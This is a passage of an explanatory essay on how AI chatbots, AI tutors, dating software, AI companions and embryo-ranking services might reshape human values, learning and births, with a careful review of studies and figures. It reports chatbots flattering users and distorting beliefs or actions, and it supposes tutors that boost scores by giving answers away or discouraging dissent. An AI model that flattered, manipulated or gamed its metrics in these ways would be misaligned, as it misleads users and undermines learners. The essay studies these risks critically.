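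Users of the flattering chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They may have started judging their friends by a higher standard because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot. If so, this small shift in preferences could raise the chatbot's satisfaction scores without improving the service, because the chatbot would look better by comparison.

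The effects are small, and the team did not find several others it looked for. Users of the flattering chatbot spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one, felt as well understood by them, and were no less willing to admit they might be wrong. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises an earlier four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the kind of chatbot people received made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but loneliness may have led them to use it more.

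Whether users want flattery depends on the alternative. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already flattering chatbot with a more extreme version, which people found less useful and less enjoyable. Users may therefore reward flattery only up to a point, and today's models may already be close to that point.

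### A shift in values that nobody asked for

Only one of these experiments measured general values after conversations in which the AI had no instruction to persuade or flatter. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas. Three groups first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the chatbots not to recommend anything and mentioned no values in their instructions. A fourth group read a fixed list of considerations that the same models had generated.

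Afterwards everyone completed a standard questionnaire on 19 values, including achievement, power, tradition and concern for others. Compared with the readers, all three conversation groups gave more weight to personal interests and less to social ones, by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Most of the change was in values concerned with a person's own success and status. The three chatbots came from different companies but shifted people's values in nearly the same direction, and participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict how much their values shifted.

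By the next task, which participants did without AI, the difference had almost vanished. Rahman and colleagues think the conversation made people focus on certain considerations for a while without changing their underlying priorities. Even a brief shift could matter to someone who makes a decision during the conversation, such as whether to take a job in another city. A person who consults an assistant before every important choice might make many decisions under this temporary influence without any lasting change in values. Because the comparison group also read AI-generated text, the experiment measured the effect of conversation relative to reading and would have missed any influence common to both.

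### Real conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had in one week of December 2025 with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic. Unlike an experiment, the study did not put people in situations designed by researchers. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, such as those in which the chatbot confirms a user's delusion about being watched, tells a user whether a partner is a bad person, or writes every message in a courtship for the user to send.

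To protect privacy, the study used language models to read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. In a test, more than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human grader's. The small model kept almost 90% of the moderate and severe cases, so the study missed some.

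Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software. At 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate for beliefs alone would still mean about 76,000 cases daily.

These figures describe *potential* distortion, because a transcript seldom shows what a user valued beforehand. The team also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 2,100 and of distorted actions in about one in 5,600, but none of distorted value judgements. This is only partly reassuring, because the method could detect a distorted value judgement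 only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had shifted might not see anything to regret.

The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where the user's judgements or actions had visibly gone wrong, probably because users in these conversations often expressed regret. Thumbs-up ratings therefore can't be relied on to reveal the cases that users fail to recognise.

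Users rated the whole conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training. Choosing answers by its scores did not much change how often replies were distorting. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause might be newer versions of Claude, a change in who leaves ratings, or users becoming more willing to confide in a chatbot.

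### What is still missing

No study has yet followed users for years. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a 1,035-person experiment on manipulative chatbots, measured beliefs only right after the conversation, which is common. The longest follow-up of an AI conversation described here, at five to ten months, covered single political issues. Studies of repeated use are shorter. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset on people who repeatedly discussed one topic with a chatbot, covers four weeks. A four-week trial of the video service in the earlier example would have ended halfway through the change of taste, while satisfaction was still low.

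Most of the experiments also tested intended influence, with researchers telling the AI to change a moral verdict, win an argument, favour one side or flatter. Their results show what such systems can do to people, and would be directly relevant if a company or government gave the same instructions. The concern about satisfaction scores is different because the influence would be a by-product that nobody had requested or thought to measure. The evidence on ordinary assistants is thinner and less alarming: a shift in values that faded by the next task, decisions that became more moderate, and rare distortions in real use whose later effects are unknown. None of this evidence comes from a system that spent years learning what keeps a particular person satisfied.

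## How AI teaching could shape the next generation

The adults in these experiments had opinions and priorities before they used a chatbot, so researchers could measure what changed. A four-year-old has few settled preferences to record. Children also change a great deal in a year under any teacher, and an untaught child would hardly be a neutral baseline. Moreover, teaching is supposed to change what pupils know and want.

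The rules for deciding which preferences count therefore work badly here. Judging a tutor by the child's initial preferences would favour one that showed cartoons. Judging it by the final ones would approve of any tutor that taught children to like whatever it gave them. What the child would have wanted without the tutor depends on who would have taught the child instead. In practice, parents, schools and governments judge on the child's behalf, and they mostly see marks.

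### What a tutor can change

A tutor can change a pupil's skills, such as solving equations, and habits of effort, such as how long the pupil works on a hard problem before asking for help. It can also change values, such as how much the pupil cares about being right or being liked. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) uses a similar division from educational theory between qualification (gaining knowledge and skills), socialisation (learning a society's norms), and subjectification (becoming a person who can think and act independently).

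Skills are the easiest of these to test, and usually the easiest to repair, since a pupil who missed fractions at 11 can learn them at 15. A habit of giving up early does more lasting damage because it reduces what the pupil learns from every later lesson.

Suppose a pupil who is stuck could get the missing step from an AI tutor in one minute or find it alone in ten. If the developer scores the tutor on problems completed, the tutor does better by giving the step immediately, because the ten minutes of struggle count as lost time. A pupil who disputes an explanation also slows the lesson down and may rate it poorly, so a tutor scored on satisfaction could do better by discouraging argument. A company could select for these behaviors without intending to, by keeping the version of its tutor that scores best.

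A trait left out of the score will not always suffer. Muir's hens became less violent when he selected families for egg production, because violence lowered the family's score. Similarly, a tutor scored on an exam that pupils sit months later without help has some reason to build persistence. The tutor must also have no access to the test. In *StudentBench* (2026), the AI tutors never saw the final questions and were forbidden to speculate about what those would cover. The study found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from an American graduate admissions test.

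### Practice marks and exam marks

An experiment with GPT-4 in autumn 2023 showed how far pupils' results with a tool can differ from what they have learned. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost. Some pupils practised with "GPT Base", which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used "GPT Tutor", which gave teacher-designed hints and withheld solutions. A control group had no AI.

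Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. The researchers then took the tools away and set an exam. Pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI, while the safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this harm. A school that looked only at practice grades would have correctly ranked GPT Tutor first, but it would have counted both tools as successes and missed the harm from GPT Base.

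Later trials have mostly been more encouraging. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, averaged the results of 14 earlier experiments on learners of various ages and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations in university courses, measured mostly by supervised pen-and-paper exams.

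*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial that Google and the organisation Fab AI ran with 1,763 pupils in 48 ordinary school mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, pupils in half the classes spent half their lessons working in pairs with Google's Gemini, in a mode that mostly asks guiding questions. Their scores on an outside company's tests rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than those of the other classes, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who started out stronger gained more. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a smaller British trial by Google and the learning platform Eedi, in which human tutors checked the AI's messages before pupils saw them. These pupils then solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils taught only by humans.

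One tutor in these trials was literally an optimizer. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 770 high-school students in Taipei took the same programming course with the same chatbot. For half of them, an algorithm estimated what the student knew, simulated many sequences of exercises, and chose the next exercise from the sequence with the highest predicted mastery. The other half worked through exercises in a fixed order. After five months, the first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without devices. The gain was 0.22 among beginners and close to zero among students who already knew some Python.

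Both groups completed about the same number of exercises, but the higher-scoring group seems to have done better because it spent more time and made more attempts on each one. In this case, optimizing for skill apparently increased effort. Chung and colleagues caution that they did not randomize effort, so something else could explain the link between effort and scores.

### When pupils choose how hard to work

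In most of these trials, a teacher or the software kept pupils working. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied what happens when the tutor is merely available. Over two school years, they randomly assigned grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools to practise mathematics with Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about the gain expected from the same practice without AI, based on earlier studies.

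Pupils mostly ignored the tutor. The typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and messaged it in only 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Of the messages sent, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The education news site Chalkbeat reported that many pupils tried to get it to give them the answers.

A tutor that pupils ignore will not reshape them, so low use limits the worry for now. But low use also gives developers a reason to change the product. In January 2026, during the trial's second year, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically, and it later redesigned the service because pupils were not seeking help. If the tutor teaches well, it makes sense to encourage pupils to use it. However, a company judged on use could also increase it by giving answers away, and pupils who want answers can already get them from an ordinary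 chatbot.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses 30 months of records on 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county, where about 80% were using AI by June 2025. After six months of use, homework marks were 18% higher and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Over about two years, entrance-exam results fell by 18% for college and 24% for high school. Most of the loss occurred among the 81% of users who finished their homework so quickly that the AI was probably doing it. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams.

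These pupils were not part of a randomized trial, so a loss of interest in school might have led some of them both to take up AI and to fall behind. The study also relied on pupils to report when they first used AI. A 20% fall was 1.4 standard deviations on the researchers' main scale, far larger than the effects in most randomized trials, although averaging marks across subjects inflates that figure. The exact size of the fall is therefore doubtful, but its timing matters more for long-run risks, because an eight-week trial would have missed most of a loss that builds up over two years.

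Lower exam marks could mean that pupils had learned less or had become less willing to try. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, separated the two by letting people skip questions. American adults solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. In the first experiment, people who had lost the assistant solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%. Those who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

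But the researchers had dropped people who solved too few of the early problems, and the AI had helped weaker participants stay in the study. A second experiment with 585 people avoided this flaw by testing everyone first. The gap in solutions shrank, with AI users solving 71% of the problems and the others 77%. AI users skipped 10% and the others 7%, a difference that could have been chance. People who had mainly asked for answers skipped more than those who had asked for hints, but they had chosen how to use the tool, so the groups may have differed from the start. The evidence for a loss of persistence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, and it comes from adults after about 15 minutes.

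AI can also help pupils build good habits. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI mentoring helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning when the designers barred it from giving answers and had it focus on strategy and reflection.

### Two national programmes

El Salvador is putting AI tutors into public schools faster than researchers can follow the pupils who use them. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) describes a World Bank-backed reform that began in ten schools in 2024, had reached 1,000 by October 2026 and aims to serve about 500,000 pupils. It includes virtual tutors and software that tracks learning in real time. In August, Martínez (2026) reported in *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* that President Nayib Bukele was promising good news about using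 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, in schools. In a programme like this, the government picks the supplier for everyone, and a family that dislikes the choice would have to leave the public system.

The main published outcome is a test score. In a social media post, *The participating students achieved results comparable to the averages in Sweden*, Bukele (2026) cited a June evaluation of 171 pilot schools by PISA for Schools, a school-level version of the OECD's international test. A comparison with Sweden cannot show what the tutors contributed. The government would need results from similar Salvadoran schools without tutors, and none will remain if, as he said, every public school has the programme within 18 months.

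Estonia's AI Leap, a partnership between the state and private companies, set out to reach about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils in its first year, 2025–26. OpenAI is one of its suppliers. *From Mamdani’s veto to enthusiasm in Estonia* (Willis, 2026) reports that the education minister wants to redesign learning on the assumption that pupils already use AI at home. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's report on its work with governments, gives survey results from the first year. Of 828 teachers who responded, 794 used AI in their work, and those who estimated the time saved gave an average of 1.8 hours a week. The pupils' learning app scored only 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction.

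OpenAI's report has no data on learning outcomes yet. It concedes that account activations, use and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and it advises governments to require independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse. This is good advice, and it carries more weight because OpenAI is a supplier. But an evaluation that measured only exam results would miss effects on students' persistence and values.

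Most children's use of AI does not depend on any ministry. The same summary cites a survey of 5,000 Europeans aged 13 to 19, in which 79% had used AI for schoolwork but only 47% had received guidance on using it.

### Toys for children under five

Some children use AI before they can read. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* presents what it calls the first systematic study of conversational AI toys for children up to five. Researchers watched children play with Gabbo, a talking soft toy, and surveyed and interviewed adults. According to CHIA's summary of the study, *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), such toys could support language development, but they often misunderstood children, were poor at pretend play and could respond inappropriately to children's emotions.

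The team observed only 14 children, according to the retailer Galaxus, and had no comparison group playing with an ordinary toy. Its observations are enough to show that such a toy can respond badly to a sad child. It would take years of follow-up to find out whether children who grow up with one come to expect less or more from friends.

### Schools, churches and a single model

Schools, churches and states have always shaped children, often deliberately. Churches made children memorize the catechism, and governments used compulsory schooling to spread national languages and loyalties, with some governments indoctrinating children outright. Software that sets fraction problems looks mild by comparison. None of the trials described here found that an AI tutor changed a child's values, but none was designed to measure that. An AI tutor may even broaden the outlook of a child who would otherwise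 have only one bad teacher.

With AI teaching, millions of children could for the first time share the same teacher. Suppose 10,000 human teachers each favour neatness or originality a little too much when they praise work, and that these biases are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 on some scale. Most of the biases cancel out, so the national average will typically be only about 0.01 from the middle. If one model with a bias drawn from the same distribution replaced all the teachers, the national average would typically be about 1 from the middle. A pupil would also meet the same bias every year, whereas human teachers' biases would have differed from year to year.

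Real teachers are less independent than this, since they attend the same colleges and follow the same curriculum. A strict state curriculum comes closest to a single model, but teachers still interpret it in their own ways. A model can also adapt to each pupil, so sharing a teacher need not make pupils identical. In Contractor and Reyes's own experiment, 211 American undergraduates wrote essays on unfamiliar topics, and the essays of those allowed to use AI were no more alike than the others. That was only one assignment, though, so it is weak evidence about the effects of twelve years of schooling. Buying from several companies may not restore variety, because three companies' chatbots shifted adults' values in nearly the same direction.

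Central updates also make change much faster, because a company can replace a model overnight, while a country takes decades to replace its teachers. Google switched models during the Sierra Leone trial, moving pupils from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks. The new model may well have been better, but the trial's result reflects both models, and schools that adopt Gemini because of that result will be using something different from what was tested. If a harm takes two years to appear, pupils may have used several different models by then.

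Central control also has an advantage. A company that discovers its tutor is discouraging questions can correct the fault in every classroom at once, and researchers can test a model on the same situation thousands of times, which they couldn't do with a human teacher. But somebody has to look for the fault, and the company's own scores may not show it. A teacher in the room can notice that a child has stopped trying before it shows up in test results. In Sierra Leone, teachers designed the lessons and led the discussions, and Google's researchers considered their work as essential to the results as Gemini.

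## How AI could influence who is born

AI could affect which children are born by introducing couples to each other, taking the place of a human partner, or ranking the embryos a couple has created through *in vitro fertilisation* (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory. Such influence shifts a population's genes in a particular direction only if it favours some heritable traits over others.

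### Software that introduces partners

American couples now most often meet online. Michael Rosenfeld and colleagues reported in 2019 that 39% of heterosexual couples who met in 2017 had met online, up from 22% in 2009. Most dating apps use a recommender system to decide whose profile each person sees, so software already strongly influences who meets whom.

AI has less influence on who likes whom. In 2017 Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel trained a machine-learning model on more than a hundred questionnaire measures from people about to go speed-dating. The model could partly predict who would be popular and who would tend to like others, but not which particular pairs would like each other. A newer model with access to years of someone's conversations would have much more information, but whether it would be enough is unknown.

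Even very good matching would not necessarily change the average of any trait. If tall people have children with tall people and short people with short people, the next generation is as tall on average as the last, but its heights vary more. For a trait that depends on many genes, raising the correlation between partners' genetic values from 0 to 0.2 increases the genetic variance among their children by 10%. If the pattern continues for many generations, the increase levels off at 25%.

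Dating apps may reduce sorting by education. Gina Potarca's 2020 analysis of 3,235 people in Switzerland found that couples who met through apps were more likely to differ in education and to live far apart. Women who met their partner through an app also had stronger intentions to have children than women who met theirs offline. These intentions may not lead to births, however, and women who wanted a family may have been more motivated to use the apps.

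A dating company can also have an incentive to influence its users' relationships, because two users who settle down together both stop paying. A company that keeps whichever version of its app retains the most users could end up with one that arranges enjoyable dates that rarely lead to lasting relationships, which might delay some births. The incentive follows from how these companies earn money, but it is conjecture that it has affected any app.

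### AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or lover. In *Smaller brains?*, Brooks (2024) calls technologies that imitate friendship and romance "artificial intimacy". Humans did not evolve any special way of dealing with computers, so people treat a companion as if it had feelings. Brooks suggests that, in the long run, people might become warier of anyone they meet through a screen, or they might feel less lonely without human company and become more solitary.

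Brooks adds that predicting evolution is even riskier than predicting technology, and that combining the two carries a "very strong possibility of being wrong". A rough calculation supports this caution. Suppose 10% of men and women take up companions and have half as many children as everyone else, and these users are one standard deviation less sociable than average. Weighted by their number of children, parents are then about 0.05 standard deviations more sociable than the population as a whole. If sociability has a heritability of 0.4, the breeder's equation gives an increase in sociability of only about 0.02 standard deviations per generation.

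The change in this example is also towards *more* sociable people. If AI companions replace partners, the people they satisfy best leave the fewest descendants, and the population slowly becomes harder for companions to satisfy. Solitary people would become more common only if being content without company helped them have or raise children, for example because AI made it easier to bring up a child alone.

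Brooks suggests that human brains might shrink further as AI takes over the work of memory, but that would happen only if people with smaller brains had more surviving children. Smaller heads could give them that advantage by making birth safer, but where caesareans are available, they already save most of the mothers and babies whom a large head would once have killed. Researchers also disagree about whether brains shrank in the past. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the evidence in 2022 and found no sign of the shrinkage that others had dated to about 3,000 years ago.

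The data on AI companion use are recent and mostly come from surveys. In a survey published in 2025 by Brian Willoughby and colleagues at Brigham Young University, 19% of American adults said they had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner. Among adults aged 30 and under, 31% of men and 23% of women said they had. Many of these people may have tried it once out of curiosity, and being single may lead people to use companions rather than the reverse. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found no reduction in time spent with other people, but it lasted only three weeks, which is too short to show an effect on partnerships.

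Nobody has yet published a sound estimate of how AI companions affect births. Researchers cannot infer the effect from falling birth rates. American fertility has been falling since 2007, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so companions did not start the decline. Housing costs, later marriage and many other factors could explain why it has continued.

Researchers have measured such effects for older media by comparing places that received them at different times. In 2012, Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found that Brazilian women had fewer children once their area could receive a television network whose soap operas mostly showed small families. Francesco Billari and colleagues reported in 2019 that fast broadband raised births among highly educated German women, perhaps by making it easier to combine work and children. A technology can therefore raise or lower births.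 Companion apps are harder to study this way because they became available almost everywhere at once.

### Grading embryos for viability

Couples who use IVF often have several embryos, and the clinic must choose which to transfer to the womb first. In the early days, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, doctors picked whichever looked healthiest. AI can now choose by grading images of each embryo for signs that it will lead to a pregnancy. In 2024 Peter Illingworth and colleagues reported a randomised trial of 1,066 patients, in which 46.5% became pregnant when software chose the embryo and 48.2% when staff did. The trial was too small to show whether the software chose as well as the staff, but the software was about ten times faster.

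This kind of grading is meant to achieve a pregnancy and doesn't predict the child's traits, but it could still change them by accident. Male embryos tend to grow slightly faster, so a preference for well-developed embryos can favour boys. In 2010, Jishan Dean and colleagues reported on births from single-embryo transfers at Australian and New Zealand clinics. Boys made up 54.1% of babies from embryos grown for five or six days, compared with 49.9% of babies from younger embryos. Those clinics were not using AI, but software that learned to favour fast growth could have the same effect.

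### The gain from choosing by polygenic score

Ranking embryos by the future child's traits requires the embryos' DNA. A *polygenic score* predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate these effects from the DNA and traits of hundreds of thousands of people. Companies often market these scores as AI, though the basic calculation is a weighted sum.

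If parents choose the highest-scoring of n embryos, the expected gain over an average embryo is

gain = E(n) × σ × √(r² / 2)

E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve, σ is the trait's standard deviation, and r² is the share of the trait's variation in the population that the score explains. The formula divides by 2 because the embryos are siblings, and only about half of the variation in scores is between children of the same parents.

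For IQ, σ is 15. With five embryos, E(n) is about 1.16, and if the score explains 5% of the variation, the gain is 1.16 × 15 × √0.025, or about 2.8 points. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues simulated embryos from real people's DNA and found a gain of about 2.5 points, using a score that explained 4.3% of the variation. The table gives the formula's results for different numbers of embryos and levels of score accuracy.

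| Embryos | Gain if the score explains 5% | Gain if it explains 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 7.3 points |
| 1,000 | 7.7 points | 15.4 points |

Selecting from 1,000 embryos gives only about twice the gain of selecting from ten, though Karavani and colleagues put the ratio at 1.7, using a rougher approximation. The accuracy of genetic prediction matters more than the number of embryos, and it is improving as genetic databases grow.

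In autumn 2026 the New York company Nucleus Genomics advertised a much larger difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, as predicted by its model, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. But Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, notes that this is the gap between the best and the worst embryo. Parents who did not use the service would, on average, get an average embryo, so the expected benefit is half the gap, or about 7 points. With five embryos, the same score would give 5.4 points, close to the outside estimate of about 5 that Komando cites. Either figure requires a score that explains about 19% of the variation in IQ, over four times as much as the one Karavani and colleagues used.

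The result for any one child is very uncertain. In an example from Karavani and colleagues, parents choose among ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. The chosen child has an expected IQ of 106 but about a one-in-four chance of being below the population average. The team also studied 28 large families whose children had grown up. According to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families, and height is much easier to predict than IQ. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* compares an expected gain of 6 IQ points with the typical 8-point difference between one person's results on two tests taken a month apart.

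The effect on a whole population is smaller still. If 1% of births used selection with a gain of 2.8 IQ points, the average would rise by about 0.03 points in a generation. In the earlier example of dogs bred for their looks, the chosen trait moved by 0.4 standard deviations a generation. That is equivalent to 6 IQ points, or about 200 times as large a change.

### Why the gain is often smaller

A score's published accuracy usually comes from comparing unrelated people, which overstates how well the score distinguishes siblings. A variant may be more common among people who do well at school partly because parents who carry it raise their children differently. This helps predict which of two strangers will do better, but it doesn't help in choosing between embryos, since they would all have the same parents. If a score explained only half as much within families as the 5% in the example,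 the gain from five embryos would fall from 2.8 points to about 2.0.

Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people studied. Most studies have used people of European descent. The variants in a score are often only markers that sit near the variants with a real effect, and a marker that goes with a particular variant in one population may not in another. If the share of variation explained fell from 5% to 1%, the gain would be about 1.2 points, although the family might pay the full price. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* adds that even for people of European ancestry, polygenic scores are too weak to be part of standard care anywhere.

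Parents who have paid for a full set of scores will probably look at more than one trait. If they give equal weight to four unrelated traits, the embryo with the best total will seldom be the best on any one of them, and the expected gain on each trait will be half what it would be if they selected for that trait alone.

Selecting embryos for one trait can also change other traits that share its genes, which is called a correlated response. Carmi Lab notes that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ goes with a higher risk of anorexia and autism. These side effects are likely to be small for any one child while the gain in IQ is small, but they would grow with the gain. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, worries that parents who choose an embryo for blue eyes may also be choosing a disease that nobody has linked to those genes. Shared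 genes can also help, since a variant that lowers the risk of heart disease may lower the risk of stroke too. A company that knows about such links can take them into account.

The case for selecting embryos against disease is stronger than the case for selecting for IQ, but the benefit depends on the family. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) gives the example of type 1 diabetes. Selection could reduce the risk by 35%, but only 0.34% of Americans have the disease, so the chance of having an affected child falls by 0.12 percentage points. A child whose father has type 1 diabetes has a risk of roughly 6%, and the same proportional reduction would lower it by about 2 percentage points. In NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), Christian Ward, a Nevada accountant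 with the disease, gives this higher risk as his reason for using Nucleus.

### Services, prices and law in 2026

In 2021 the American company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby born from an embryo chosen with polygenic scores. Several competing companies now offer different predictions. NPR reports that Orchid, in California, predicts only health risks, while Herasight, in North Carolina, also predicts height, body mass index, longevity and IQ. Nucleus also predicts eye and hair colour, baldness, acne and left-handedness. By December 2026 Nucleus also offered to screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

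Nucleus charges about $6,000, and other companies charge up to $50,000. IVF costs thousands more and carries medical risks. Some couples need it to have a child, but others go through it only to have embryos to choose from, which *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) calls "elective IVF".

Few people have used these services so far. In May 2026 the companies told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, leading to dozens and possibly hundreds of births. By comparison, 1% of American births is about 36,000 babies a year. IVF accounts for only about 2% of American births, and *Embryo selection*, a generally favourable analysis, doubts that selection could ever pass about 10% of births, because so few people would go through IVF.

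Demand could still grow substantially. In a survey that Michelle Meyer and colleagues published in 2023, 38% of Americans said that if they were already having IVF, they would be more likely than not to use free embryo screening to improve a child's chance of attending a top college. People were more willing when told that most others were doing it. This fits the argument in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) that the companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the start.

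American law allows parents to choose embryos for any of these traits. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, says clinics should not offer polygenic screening outside supervised research, and that choosing traits such as intelligence or eye colour is outside the scope of reproductive medicine. But its opinion does not bind the companies. In September 2026 the advertising industry's own watchdog found that Nucleus overstated the accuracy of its predictions and recommended changing its advertisements. Nucleus will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

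Britain permits embryo screening only to avoid serious inherited disease, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*. That rule is hard to enforce across borders. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British patients were asking clinics for their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company for ranking. The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* reports that companies in Australia do not offer the tests.

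### When many parents follow one ranking

Parents who choose embryos for themselves will want different things. One couple may want to avoid Alzheimer's disease and another may want a tall child, so their choices change the population in different ways. A company that combines its scores into a single ranking has to decide how much each trait counts, and parents who simply take the top embryo accept that decision. If most parents used one company, its weights would shape the population much as a breed standard shapes a breed, and an error in a score would skew all those parents' choices in the same direction.

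The American Society for Reproductive Medicine warns that embryo rankings could steer parents even if the final choice remains theirs. A screening panel can also make the diseases it omits seem less important. The society also worries that selection will reduce genetic diversity, but this concern is weaker at present because the embryos come from many different couples, so following one ranking does not cause inbreeding.

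Mistakes would take a long time to discover. The first child chosen by polygenic score is only about five, and a prediction about Alzheimer's disease can't be checked for sixty years or more. In the meantime, a company's sales depend on what parents expect. A wider predicted gap between embryos makes the service look more valuable, whether or not the children turn out differently. A company could therefore do well for decades without evidence of how its choices affected the people it helped to select.

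### How this differs from dog breeding

Dog breeders choose which dogs mate and how many litters each will have. No person or company controls human reproduction in this way. Parents who rank embryos choose only among their own potential children, and everyone else goes on having children as before.

Human generations are also much longer than dog generations. A dog can have puppies at two, so ten generations can pass in two or three decades. Ten human generations take about 250 years. Scores, fashions and laws would change many times in that time, and people could abandon a bad practice after one generation.

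Choosing a child's traits also differs from dog breeding. A breeder sells most puppies to strangers, while parents raise the child themselves and have no breed standard to follow. Kian Sadeghi, the head of Nucleus, says parents want "a better version of themselves", which would be different in every family. Parents can also ask a child what is wrong, though like devoted Pug owners, they may overlook a harm that seems normal.

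Some of these differences would weaken if several new technologies arrived together. NPR describes a combination that futurists call the "Gattaca Stack", after a 1997 film about genetic selection. The stack would add lab-grown eggs and sperm, embryo editing and artificial wombs to polygenic screening.

Lab-grown eggs would make IVF much easier for women and could supply hundreds of embryos at a time. They could also remove the long wait between generations. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom described how scientists might pick the best embryos, grow eggs and sperm from their cells, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. If each round took six months, ten generations would take five years. The scores used to pick embryos would become less reliable with each round, as predictions of selection do in dogs, and no embryo from the earlier rounds would have grown into a person who could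 show whether something had gone wrong.

Embryo editing would let parents choose gene variants that neither of them carries, so a company could sell the same change to thousands of unrelated families. Since 2015 the US Congress has used spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering proposals to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

Artificial wombs would matter most for who controls reproduction. Today every child needs a woman willing to carry it, which limits what a company or government can do without people's cooperation. An institution with artificial wombs and a supply of lab-grown eggs could decide how many children to produce and which embryos to use. Those children could also have no parents to notice how they fared.

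## How small influences add up over generations

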